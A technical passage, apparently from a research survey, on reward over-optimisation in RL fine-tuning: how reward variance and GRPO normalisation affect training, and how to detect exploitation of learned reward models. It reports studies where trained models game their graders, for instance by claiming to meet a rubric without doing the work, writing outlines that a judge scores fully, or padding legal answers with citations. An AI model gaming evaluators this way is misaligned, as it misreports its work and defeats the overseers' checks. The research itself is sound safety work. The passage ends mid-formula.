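The spread of scores narrows while the policy improves and widens again as it gets worse. An engineer who used falling variance as the warning sign would therefore get a false alarm early on and no warning of the later decline.

Yano and colleagues measured how often these conditions arise by using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the wider spread. Drawing more answers still usually helped. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smaller reward models, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% at $n = 32$ to 37.3% at $n = 8{,}192$, but accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7% in the cases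 that the researchers classed as reward hacking.

The condition may be so much more common than the damage partly because the wider spread is often on the low-scoring side. On GSM8K, the wrong answers' scores had a longer tail on the left than on the right under all six reward models. Very low scores add to the variance, but best-of-n never selects them. In other cases, the turnover may occur only with more draws than were tested.

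A fall in variance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for over-optimisation. The true reward can stall or fall while the variance of the scores stays level or grows, and the variance can shrink because training has removed bad answers. The upper tail of the scores is more informative, because it contains the answers that further optimisation will make common. Its shape shows how much higher the scores can go, but not whether the high-scoring answers are good.

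## What does low reward variance do to further training?

Once a policy's answers receive similar rewards, further training has smaller differences to learn from. An algorithm that uses the raw rewards will learn more slowly and may stall. One that rescales the rewards for each prompt to a standard spread will keep making full-sized updates, but it may be learning from the reward model's errors.

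### Why learning stalls

Policy-gradient algorithms change the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the mean reward fastest. For one prompt, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The second step holds because probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ is zero. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its factors, then gives

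$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\|^2\big]}$$

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound in this form. The second factor doesn't involve the reward, so the standard deviation of the scores limits the size of the gradient. If all the answers score the same, the gradient is zero, whether they are all excellent or all wrong.

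*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that the gradient also vanishes under PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

A small example shows how severe the slowdown can be. Suppose a policy chooses between a good answer with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and has one adjustable logit for each. If training follows the gradient continuously, the probability $p$ of the good answer rises at the rate

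$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\,p^2(1-p)^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Var}[r]^2$$

If the good answer starts at 1%, it takes about 54 units of training time to reach 50%. If it starts at 0.01%, it takes about 5,000. The exponential tilt only has to be twice as strong in the second case ($s = 9.2$ instead of 4.6), because the mean reward rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}[r]$ as $s$ increases. The optimal policy can therefore be the same in both cases but take far longer to reach from the lower starting probability.

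Razin and colleagues prove a more general limit. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the mean reward on some prompt has risen by a fixed amount $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The variance is that of the proxy reward at the start of training, but the limit applies to gains in the true reward as well. The hard part of the proof is to rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. Razin and colleagues do this by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

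Dividing the initial variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The actual time can increase by much more. In the two-answer example, the variance is 99 times smaller in the second case, which multiplies the theorem's minimum by 4.6, but the time to reach 50% is 93 times longer.

### Accurate reward models can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Even a perfectly accurate model can give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The reward variance is then tiny, so training on that model is slow.

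Razin and colleagues study a simplified policy with a separate logit for every answer. They prove that, for any starting policy of this kind, some perfectly accurate reward model makes a given improvement take arbitrarily long. Another reward model ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but produces the improvement quickly, because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others. Small score differences don't hinder best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking.

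They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, each with a different mix of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth proxy by squeezing the gold reward's scores together without changing their order. The table shows some of the reward models, with their scores normalised to a common scale.

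| Reward used in training | Initial reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

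After one pass through the training prompts, the initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in gold reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain in gold reward, at 0.94.

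These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to train with. They point out that accuracy can matter more in other sets of reward models. Still, training on the squeezed reward clearly worked less well than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

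With longer training, the gold reward of the policies trained on proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, a reward model called RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy. High variance speeds up training even when the reward model is inaccurate, as this one was, so RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest gains in proxy reward but not in gold reward.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that is effective for training at the start may be ineffective later. This is harmless if the policy has already learned what it should, as Tan and colleagues believe it had in most of their uniform groups. But if the policy has settled on flawed answers that all score the same, the reward won't move it away from them.

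### Normalisation makes small differences count

In symbols, GRPO's advantage for answer $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, such as 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. Here are the results for two groups of four answers:

| | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
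| Narrow group | 0.899, 0.900, 0.900, 0.901 | 0.0007 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Wide group | 0, 5, 5, 10 | 3.5 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

The two groups have the same influence on training, although the differences in the second are 5,000 times larger. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, normalisation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1.

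Normalisation therefore removes the cause of the stall. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation cancels the first factor in the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, so the gradient no longer has to shrink as the scores get closer together. Only a group with identical scores still contributes nothing to the gradient.

Normalisation can help when differences in score reflect real differences in quality. If one of eight attempts at a hard problem is correct, normalisation raises its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65, so the policy learns more from a rare success. It becomes a problem when the differences are mostly error. Suppose the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1, quality accounts for 99% of the variance in scores. If that standard deviation falls to 0.05, quality accounts for only 20%, but the normalised advantages are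 as large as before.

Sampling more answers averages out errors that are random. If $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the reward without noise and $\sigma_\epsilon$ that of the noise, then before normalisation the ratio of the true gradient to its sampling error is at most

$$\sqrt{G}\,\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_\epsilon}$$

This follows from a proof in *RAGEN-2* if $\sigma_q$ replaces the standard deviation of the observed reward in the published bound. That standard deviation includes the noise, so the published bound can never fall below $\sqrt{G}$, even when the reward contains no signal.

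A frozen reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. If it slightly overrates a certain style, every group that contains the style pushes the policy towards it, and larger groups don't cancel the error.

### Image models with closely bunched scores

Images generated from the same prompt often look similar, so a reward model gives them nearly equal scores. GRPO turns the small gaps between these scores into large advantages, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call "illusory advantage". They argue that this is why image generators learn to exploit their reward models. When they trained an image generator on a reward model called HPSv2, the images became over-saturated. With another, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while their scores kept rising.

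The researchers also derive a factor of $1/\sigma$ in the gradient, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, and conclude that the gradient grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. However, this factor multiplies the differences between the rewards and their mean, which shrink along with $\sigma$, so the update stays about the same size. The harm comes from making a full-sized update when the scores contain little information.

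They add that capping the advantages would only slow the exploitation, because the reward model would still score the wrong images higher. Their method instead scores each image by the share of pairwise comparisons it wins, which increases the variance within groups.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis, using the example of CLIPScore, a model that scores how well an image matches its prompt. After normalisation, scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, although the second set may differ only by noise. The paper proves that normalisation gives a biased estimate of the true advantage, weighted by roughly $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. This weight can greatly overstate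 the advantage when scores are close.

They propose dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, and raising the size of each advantage to a power above 1, which makes small advantages count for less. They compared this with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, on GenEval, a test of how well images follow their prompts:

| Image model | DanceGRPO | Proposed method |
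|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.9 billion parameters) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1 Dev (12 billion parameters) | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Sun and colleagues attribute FLUX.1 Dev's low score under DanceGRPO to exploitation. Their method changes both the normalisation and the weighting of large advantages, so these results don't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

### An ablation of normalisation

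Wang tested normalisation more directly in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a single-author preprint from July 2026. The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. The model made four attempts at each task and earned 10 points for success and nothing for failure. At each step, it also received a small bonus if its predictions of what it would see next became more accurate, or an equal deduction if they became less accurate. Together, these bonuses and deductions could raise or lower the score for an attempt by at most 0.1 points.

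A bonus that small seems harmless next to a reward of 10. But when all four attempts fail, the bonus may be the main difference left between them. Let $s_i$ be the accumulated change in the prediction score for attempt $i$, and $\lambda$ the weight of the bonus. If nothing else varies and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\bar s}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

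When every attempt in a group fails, normalisation cancels the bonus's weight, so a smaller bonus gives the same update. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages in these groups were between 7 and 9 at each weight. They could get this large because the software normalised over all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 values at once, rather than over one total per attempt.

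With this reward, the agent learned to make its surroundings predictable. Its predictions became perfectly accurate, but it stopped completing tasks and every attempt ran to the 50-step limit. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

| Bonus | Division by the standard deviation | Success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49.5% |
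| None | No | 52.6% |
| For accurate predictions | Yes | 1.0% |
| For accurate predictions | No | 51.6% |
| For accurate predictions | Yes, but leaving out groups of failures | 39.6% |
| Random, with the same variance | Yes | 23.4% |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse. The random bonus lowered the success rate but didn't drive it to zero, which suggests that magnified noise can be harmful but a magnified reward that the policy can control is worse. Most settings were run only once, so the ten-point differences are uncertain, but the gap between 1.0% and 51.6% is far larger than the variation Wang measured between evaluations. Training also collapsed with groups of 8 and 16 attempts.

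Turning off the division after the collapse didn't help. One agent had already spent 70 steps in the collapsed state, and its success rate stayed at zero in all eleven later evaluations. It no longer completed any tasks, so it had no successful attempts to learn from.

### When the reward signal fades in agents

In an earlier study of agents, a fall in reward spread came before the decline in performance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained models with 500 million parameters on three simple tasks. In Bandit the agent chose between options with uncertain payoffs, in FrozenLake it crossed slippery ice without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it pushed boxes onto targets. In the runs with PPO, the main events happened at about these steps:

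| | Standard deviation of reward | Mean reward | First spike in gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest at step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Sokoban | Collapses at step 10 | Collapses at step 10 | Step 110 |

On Bandit, the agent's reasoning was varied at first but later turned into repeated phrases, a failure the researchers call the Echo Trap. The spread of rewards gave about 50 steps of warning on two tasks and none on the third. The mean reward on Bandit kept rising for 50 steps after the spread reached its lowest point, so an engineer who stopped there would have lost some real improvement.

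The spikes in gradient size are compatible with the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, because the bound applies to the exact gradient of the mean reward. The measured gradient also includes sampling error and the effect of an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that encourages varied output.

The researchers tested whether the loss of spread contributed to the collapse by training only on the prompts with the most variable rewards. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% of prompts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. The benefit with GRPO was modest.

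*RAGEN-2* offers an explanation based on the training objective, which combines the reward with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Neither extra term depends on how well the agent did. When reward variance is low, the reward's part of the gradient gets weaker while the part from the extra terms stays the same. The extra terms then dominate the update and push the policy towards reasoning that would fit any input. This reasoning can still vary between attempts, so its entropy may remain high.

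The researchers call this template collapse. To detect it, they took the reasoning the agent wrote for one prompt and calculated how likely the model was to write the same text for each prompt in the batch. If the text is no more likely for the original prompt than for the others, the reasoning no longer depends on the input. They found that this dependence declined before task performance did.

The paper sorted prompts into six bins by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The reward gradient increased with each step up in variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six bins. For the prompts with the least variance, the paper inconsistently describes the reward gradient both as nearly vanishing and as substantial but uninformative. We would expect the second if the algorithm normalises rewards within groups.

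In another experiment, they ranked the prompts by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained a separate Sokoban agent on each quarter. The agents trained on the two most variable quarters succeeded 21.1% and 19.5% of the time, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. The agents' reasoning also depended less on the input as variance fell. This is good evidence that agents learn less from low-variance prompts. It is weaker evidence that the extra terms are the cause, because even without them an agent can learn little from a prompt on which every attempt gets the same reward.

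Across runs with different settings, task success had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the best measure of dependence on the input. Its rank correlations with measures of entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.63 with task reward.

The proposed remedy is to rank prompts by reward variance at each step and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90%. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The average improved for every algorithm and model in the comparison.

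Filtering didn't always help. With GRPO on FrozenLake, it lowered peak success by 3 points in one setup and 5 in another. In the second setup, reward variance was similar across prompts, so the filter discarded useful data almost at random. Where filtering did help on FrozenLake, the advantage disappeared when the researchers made 80% or more of the agent's moves random, because luck then produced much of the variance.

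The agents in all three studies received their rewards from the environment or from fixed rules, not from a learned reward model. The gradient algebra applies to any reward, but filtering may not work as well with a learned reward model, because high variance can mean that the model scores wrong answers well above right ones. In the earlier example with false claims, the variance of the learned reward at $s = 4$ was as high as at the start, but the learned reward's correlation with the true reward had become strongly negative. A filter that favours high-variance prompts would keep such a prompt in the training set.

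### When low variance becomes a cause

Suppose nine in ten of a policy's answers to a prompt score 0.90, and the rest begin with a needless apology, which the reward model scores slightly higher. If the policy has one logit for answers with the apology and one for answers without, we can calculate how long training takes to raise the share of answers with the apology from 10% to 90%. The table leaves out the KL penalty and assumes large groups.

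| Extra score for the apology | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time without normalisation | 13 | 133 | 1,328 |
| Training time with normalisation | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The smallest error hardly matters without normalisation, because the policy would take so long to learn it. Normalisation makes the policy learn it 250 times faster, as quickly as it would learn a large error.

Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty. Without it, an extra score of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$ would give an exponential tilt that raises the share of apologies only from 10% to 10.9%. GRPO usually keeps the penalty outside the normalised reward, so dividing the rewards by their standard deviation of 0.003 has the same effect as reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.0003. As the apology spreads, the standard deviation rises to 0.005 when half the answers include it, then falls towards zero. The equivalent $\beta$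 therefore never exceeds 0.0005, which is too small to stop the policy from moving towards apologising every time.

The initial fall in reward variance could have been entirely healthy, with training removing all the bad answers and leaving only good ones that the reward model scores almost equally. An algorithm that uses raw rewards may then change the policy little, apart from drift under the KL and entropy terms, but one that normalises rewards within groups will keep optimising the small remaining differences in score. Depending on the algorithm, low variance can therefore cause later over-optimisation as well as being a symptom of it.

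## Which measurements separate improvement from exploitation?

The proxy reward can't distinguish improvement from exploitation, because an error in the reward model affects every statistic we calculate from its scores. The deciding evidence has to come from outside the reward model, for example from a stronger judge, a program that checks results, or people who know the subject.

### Scoring the same answers twice

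The most direct test is to score the same answers with the reward model and with an independent evaluator, meaning one that the policy hasn't been trained against:

1. Choose one set of prompts from training and another that the policy has never seen, and keep their results separate.
2. Sample the same number of answers to each prompt from the reference policy and from each saved version of the trained policy, with the same temperature and length limit.
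3. Score every answer with both the frozen reward model and the evaluator, without telling the evaluator which policy wrote it.
4. For each prompt, calculate the mean and variance of both sets of scores. Then subtract the reference policy's mean on that prompt from each score and pool the results to find lower quantiles, such as the 5th percentile.
5. Average the changes over prompts, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other.

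Pooling helps because bad answers may be rare. If 5% of the answers to a prompt are seriously bad, eight samples have a 34% chance of including one, and 64 samples have a 96% chance.

If an evaluator gives the same answer different grades each time, this noise adds to the variance of the grades. We can estimate the noise variance by grading some answers twice and taking half the mean squared difference between the two grades, then subtract it from the total variance.

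The table gives the likely interpretation of the independent scores when the proxy reward's mean has risen and its variance within prompts has fallen. The table is based on the arguments so far and is not a published test.

| Independent mean | Independent spread | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls, and the lower quantiles rise | Improvement: the policy gives fewer bad answers |
| Rises | Stays the same or grows | Better answers on average, but the proxy misses differences that remain |
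| Unchanged | Falls | More consistent answers, but no better on average |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No gain in quality, and a proxy that no longer separates the answers |
| Falls | Any change | Exploitation, if reading the answers confirms it |

The mean true reward matters more than its spread. In the earlier example with false claims, the true reward ended up less spread out than at the start only because most of the answers had become wrong. If the evaluator only marks answers right or wrong, the pass rate determines the spread within a prompt, so the spread adds no information.

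Evaluators should compare the trained model with both the reference policy and the best earlier version of the model. If it does worse than either, the cause may be mundane, such as a length limit that cuts answers off, so they should read a sample of its answers before blaming the reward model.

### A regrading that halved one model's score

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In both, a larger teacher model had the rubric for each question. One student model learned to imitate the teacher's complete answers. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a method called on-policy distillation. Both students then trained with GRPO, and Qwen3-32B judged how much of the rubric each answer met.

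By step 600, the distilled student had the higher reward, but both scores looked good. The researchers then searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or asserted that the answer was correct. They had Qwen3-32B regrade the answers containing such phrases, and told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for criteria about content.

| Preparation | Original score | Share of answers regraded | Score after regrading |
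|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.830 | 75.2% | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 1.7% | 0.889 |

The imitation student's regraded answers lost 0.57 points on average. One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The imitation student wrote that its answer contained the full derivation and met the rubric, and it scored 1.000. The distilled student wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

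In 41.2% of the prompt groups, all eight of the imitation student's answers received full credit. The rubric score had zero variance in those groups, and they would have looked like complete success in a training plot.

The distilled student's average score of 0.889 is weaker evidence than it seems. Qwen3-32B regraded only 1.7% of the student's answers. Rubric scores run from 0 to 1, so regrading could lower the average by at most 0.017, however poor the other answers were. The result mainly shows that this student rarely used the suspicious phrases.

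A search for known phrases can also miss a new shortcut. In another run, the researchers no longer told the teacher to maximise the rubric score. The imitation student then learned to write outlines of an answer, with instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave one of these outlines full marks. Detecting the outlines required a new rule that looked for lists of such instructions. By step 896 the rule flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

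Wang and colleagues also had a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, grade answers to a set of held-out science questions, again with instructions to ignore unsupported claims. With 3 billion parameters, the imitation student scored 0.682 and the distilled student 0.735. With 7 billion, they scored 0.815 and 0.829. These gaps are far smaller than the 0.485 gap after regrading. The two evaluations used different questions, sampling settings and judges, so we can't tell which is more accurate. GPT-4o-mini may be too lenient, since it accepted many criteria in *Rubric Dropout* that a stronger judge rejected, although the policy in that paper had been trained against GPT-4o-mini.

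### When the evaluator makes the same mistakes

The regrading was only partly independent of the original rewards because Qwen3-32B produced both. The new instructions could correct its tendency to accept claims as true, but any error in its knowledge of science would have affected both scores.

In the example with false claims, the true share of correct answers falls from 59% to 22% between $s = 0$ and $s = 8$, but a shared error could hide this drop. Suppose an evaluator marks every correct answer as correct, but also accepts some of the wrong answers that claim to have followed every instruction. If it accepts 48% of these false claims, the measured share of correct answers would stay the same, and if it accepts more, the measured share would rise.

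Automatic checks can share the proxy's errors too. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, with a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Sahoo and Shenk then checked whether the citations had a plausible form, and every case name they extracted from the trained model's held-out answers passed. This check can't detect invented cases with plausible names, which would require looking them up in a database.

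Human graders have a similar weakness. Sahoo and Shenk argue that lay readers treat dense citations and formal language as signs of authority whether or not the answer is correct. A grader who can't check the substance may therefore reward the same features as the proxy.

One safeguard is to have experts check a random sample of answers from each policy, and to subtract the evaluator's average error on that sample from its mean score. Each policy needs its own sample because training can change the size of the error. In the example, the mean score from the evaluator that accepts 48% of false claims is only 0.4 percentage points too high for the reference policy, but 38 points too high for the trained policy. Checking 200 of the trained policy's answers would estimate the 38-point error to within about 7 points.

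### Correlation between proxy and true reward

If training logs contain both rewards, we can calculate their correlation over the most recent $W$ answers:

$$\rho_t = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{U_i\}_{i=t-W}^{t},\ \{V_i\}_{i=t-W}^{t}\big)$$

Sahoo and Shenk expect this correlation to be close to 1 when the proxy is healthy and to drift to zero or below when the policy exploits it. In their run, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but the correlation stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.020. Accuracy on separate test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

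Most of that fall came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The reward kept increasing with length beyond the 256-token limit, and the model had to put its answer last, so longer responses reached the limit before giving one.

The correlation correctly showed that the reward was only weakly related to correctness. But since it was near zero from the start, it couldn't show when the damage occurred. The formula also pools data from different prompts and training steps. If both rewards rise during the window, they can correlate even when the proxy doesn't score good answers higher than bad ones on any single prompt.

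Calculating the correlation within prompts, for one saved version of the policy, avoids this mixing. A narrow range of scores weakens the correlation, so its size is still hard to interpret. Its sign is more useful because, under the exponential tilt, it shows whether further optimisation would raise or lower the true reward.

A clearly negative correlation is therefore a reason to stop. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.1 from zero requires about 400 independently graded answers.

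The scoring rule for the true reward also matters. Sahoo and Shenk gave a correct answer 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. Their test results imply that the average score fell from about 0.10 before training to about 0.03 afterwards, although accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right scores 0 on average, the same as a missing answer, so a model that stops answering seems hardly worse than one that guesses.

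### Whether the highest-scoring answers are the best

Optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores, so a reward model can rank most answers well and still be unsafe to optimise. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, propose a test of those answers for best-of-n. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at quantile $u$ of the proxy scores, so that $Q(0.99)$ describes answers that outscore 99% of the others. The mean true reward of the best-of-n winner is

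$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ moves towards the top quantiles. At $n = 64$, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. The mean true reward can fall as $n$ increases only if $Q$ decreases somewhere.

The test statistic compares the answers above some quantile $\tau$ with the average answer:

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 Q(u)\,du - \int_0^1 Q(u)\,du$$

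A negative value means the top-scoring answers are worse than average. The statistic depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect it.

The choice of $\tau$ is important. Suppose 50% of answers are correct below the 80th percentile of scores, 90% are correct between the 80th and 98th, and only 10% are correct in the top 2%. Best-of-n then has these results:

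| n | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct winners | 56% | 71% | 52% | 16% |

For the top eighth of scores, $T_\tau$ is 0.21, which looks safe even though best-of-32 does worse than a random choice. For the top 2%, it is −0.46. A flaw in the highest scores can go undetected until $n is large enough to sample them, and a pool of 32 answers can't reliably predict how best-of-1,000 will perform.

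Gui and colleagues applied the test to public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and 13 learned reward models. The statistic for the top eighth was negative in six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all on a programming test called MBPP+. The researchers chose a limit on $n$ using half of the data and tested it on the other half. In the six negative combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32.

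They also measured how well the tail statistic predicted where a limit would help, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen case in which the limit helped above one in which it didn't. The tail statistic had an AUC of 0.983. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. The tail statistic's main advantage is that it shows which values of $n$ are risky.

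The test requires correct labels for the answers. When it is applied to the reference policy, it also can't show what a policy will do after reinforcement learning has made it write answers unlike those in the pool.

### Signals from inside the models

Other methods look for warning signs in a model's internal representations, which would avoid the need to grade every answer. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) build on their earlier reward model, InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each answer into a vector, using a training objective that favours information about people's preferences and penalises all other information.

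The detector compares the trained policy's answers with those of the reference policy. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the reference answers' vectors. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an answer with vector $v$ is

$$d^2 = (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance $d$ measures how far a vector is from the reference mean, relative to the usual variation in each direction. Suppose the vector has two independent components, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 from the mean in the first component gives $d^2 = 0.25$, but the same shift in the second gives $d^2 = 25$. If the reference vectors are Gaussian, only 1% of them have $d^2$ above 9.2, so the detector would flag an answer with the second shift but not one with the first. Miao and colleagues use the share of flagged answers to measure how severe the exploitation is.

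The method was tested on four language models and 15 datasets. The share of flagged answers was low early in training and then rose sharply. The answers that GPT-4 identified as exploitative were far from the reference answers. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers didn't reliably indicate exploitation, so developers would need to train a special reward model to use the method.

GPT-4 identified exploitation from a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the experiments provide less evidence about new kinds of exploitation. An outlier is an answer unlike the reference policy's, so outlier detection could flag a much better answer and would miss a flaw that was already common before training.

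Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that answers with more similar hidden states in the policy's deep layers tended to have closer reward-model scores. They used the hidden states to keep updating the reward model during training rather than to detect exploitation.

The similarity between answers could still help show whether reward variance fell because the answers became less varied or because the reward model scores different answers alike. But it can't show whether the answers are good, so it can't replace an independent evaluation. Like other internal signals, such as length, perplexity, KL divergence and disagreement among several reward models, similarity is best used to decide which answers to examine first.

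### Stopping when outside scores fall

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler approach, which is to evaluate the policy regularly during training, stop the run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score, and keep the best saved version. In the paper's main test, this rule stopped 99.3% of the runs that showed exploitation and only 1.5% of the healthy runs. Of all the runs it stopped, 98.3% were cases of exploitation.

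However, all of these runs were simulated, with evaluation curves that the researchers generated from formulas. In the exploitative runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined, while in the healthy runs it kept rising apart from random noise. The researchers therefore tested the rule on a pattern they had built into the data. They say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records.

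With the noisiest evaluations tested, the rule stopped 14.0% of healthy runs, and 81.1% of the runs it stopped were exploitative. Real runs could produce more false alarms, because a healthy policy may stop improving. If its true quality is constant and the evaluation noise is independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Over six evaluations, the rule would stop such a run about half the time. Stopping it would do little harm, since the best version is saved, but it wouldn't be evidence of exploitation.

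The simulation supports frequent evaluation. The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time when evaluations came after every 5% of training, but less than 1% when they came after every 30%.

### The spread of scores as a detector

Gui and colleagues included one predictor that needed no labels, the spread of the scores in the upper tail. Its AUC was 0.355, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval, 0.133 to 0.589, includes 0.5, so the predictor may have been uninformative rather than misleading.

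This study compared combinations of tasks and reward models on fixed sets of answers, so it didn't quite test falling reward variance, which occurs during training as one policy's answers change. *RAGEN* comes closer, because reward spread fell before collapse in two of its three tasks, but those rewards came from the tasks themselves. With a learned reward model, the same fall could also occur because the policy has stopped giving bad answers, so an engineer who sees one should have a sample of the answers graded independently before deciding whether to stop training.

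## Which remedies correct the reward, and which only change its spread?

An engineer can restore the variance in reward scores without correcting any errors in the reward model. Some remedies only spread the scores out, and others limit how much the policy can change to raise them. Correcting the reward takes new information about which answers are better.

### Stretching the scores

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, replace the scores in each group of answers with new ones that have the largest possible variance. Number the answers from the highest original score $r_1$ to the lowest $r_n$, and let $p_i$ be the reference policy's probability of answer $i$, rescaled so that the group adds up to 1. If the reward model's scores run from $m$ to $M$, the new scores $z_i$ solve

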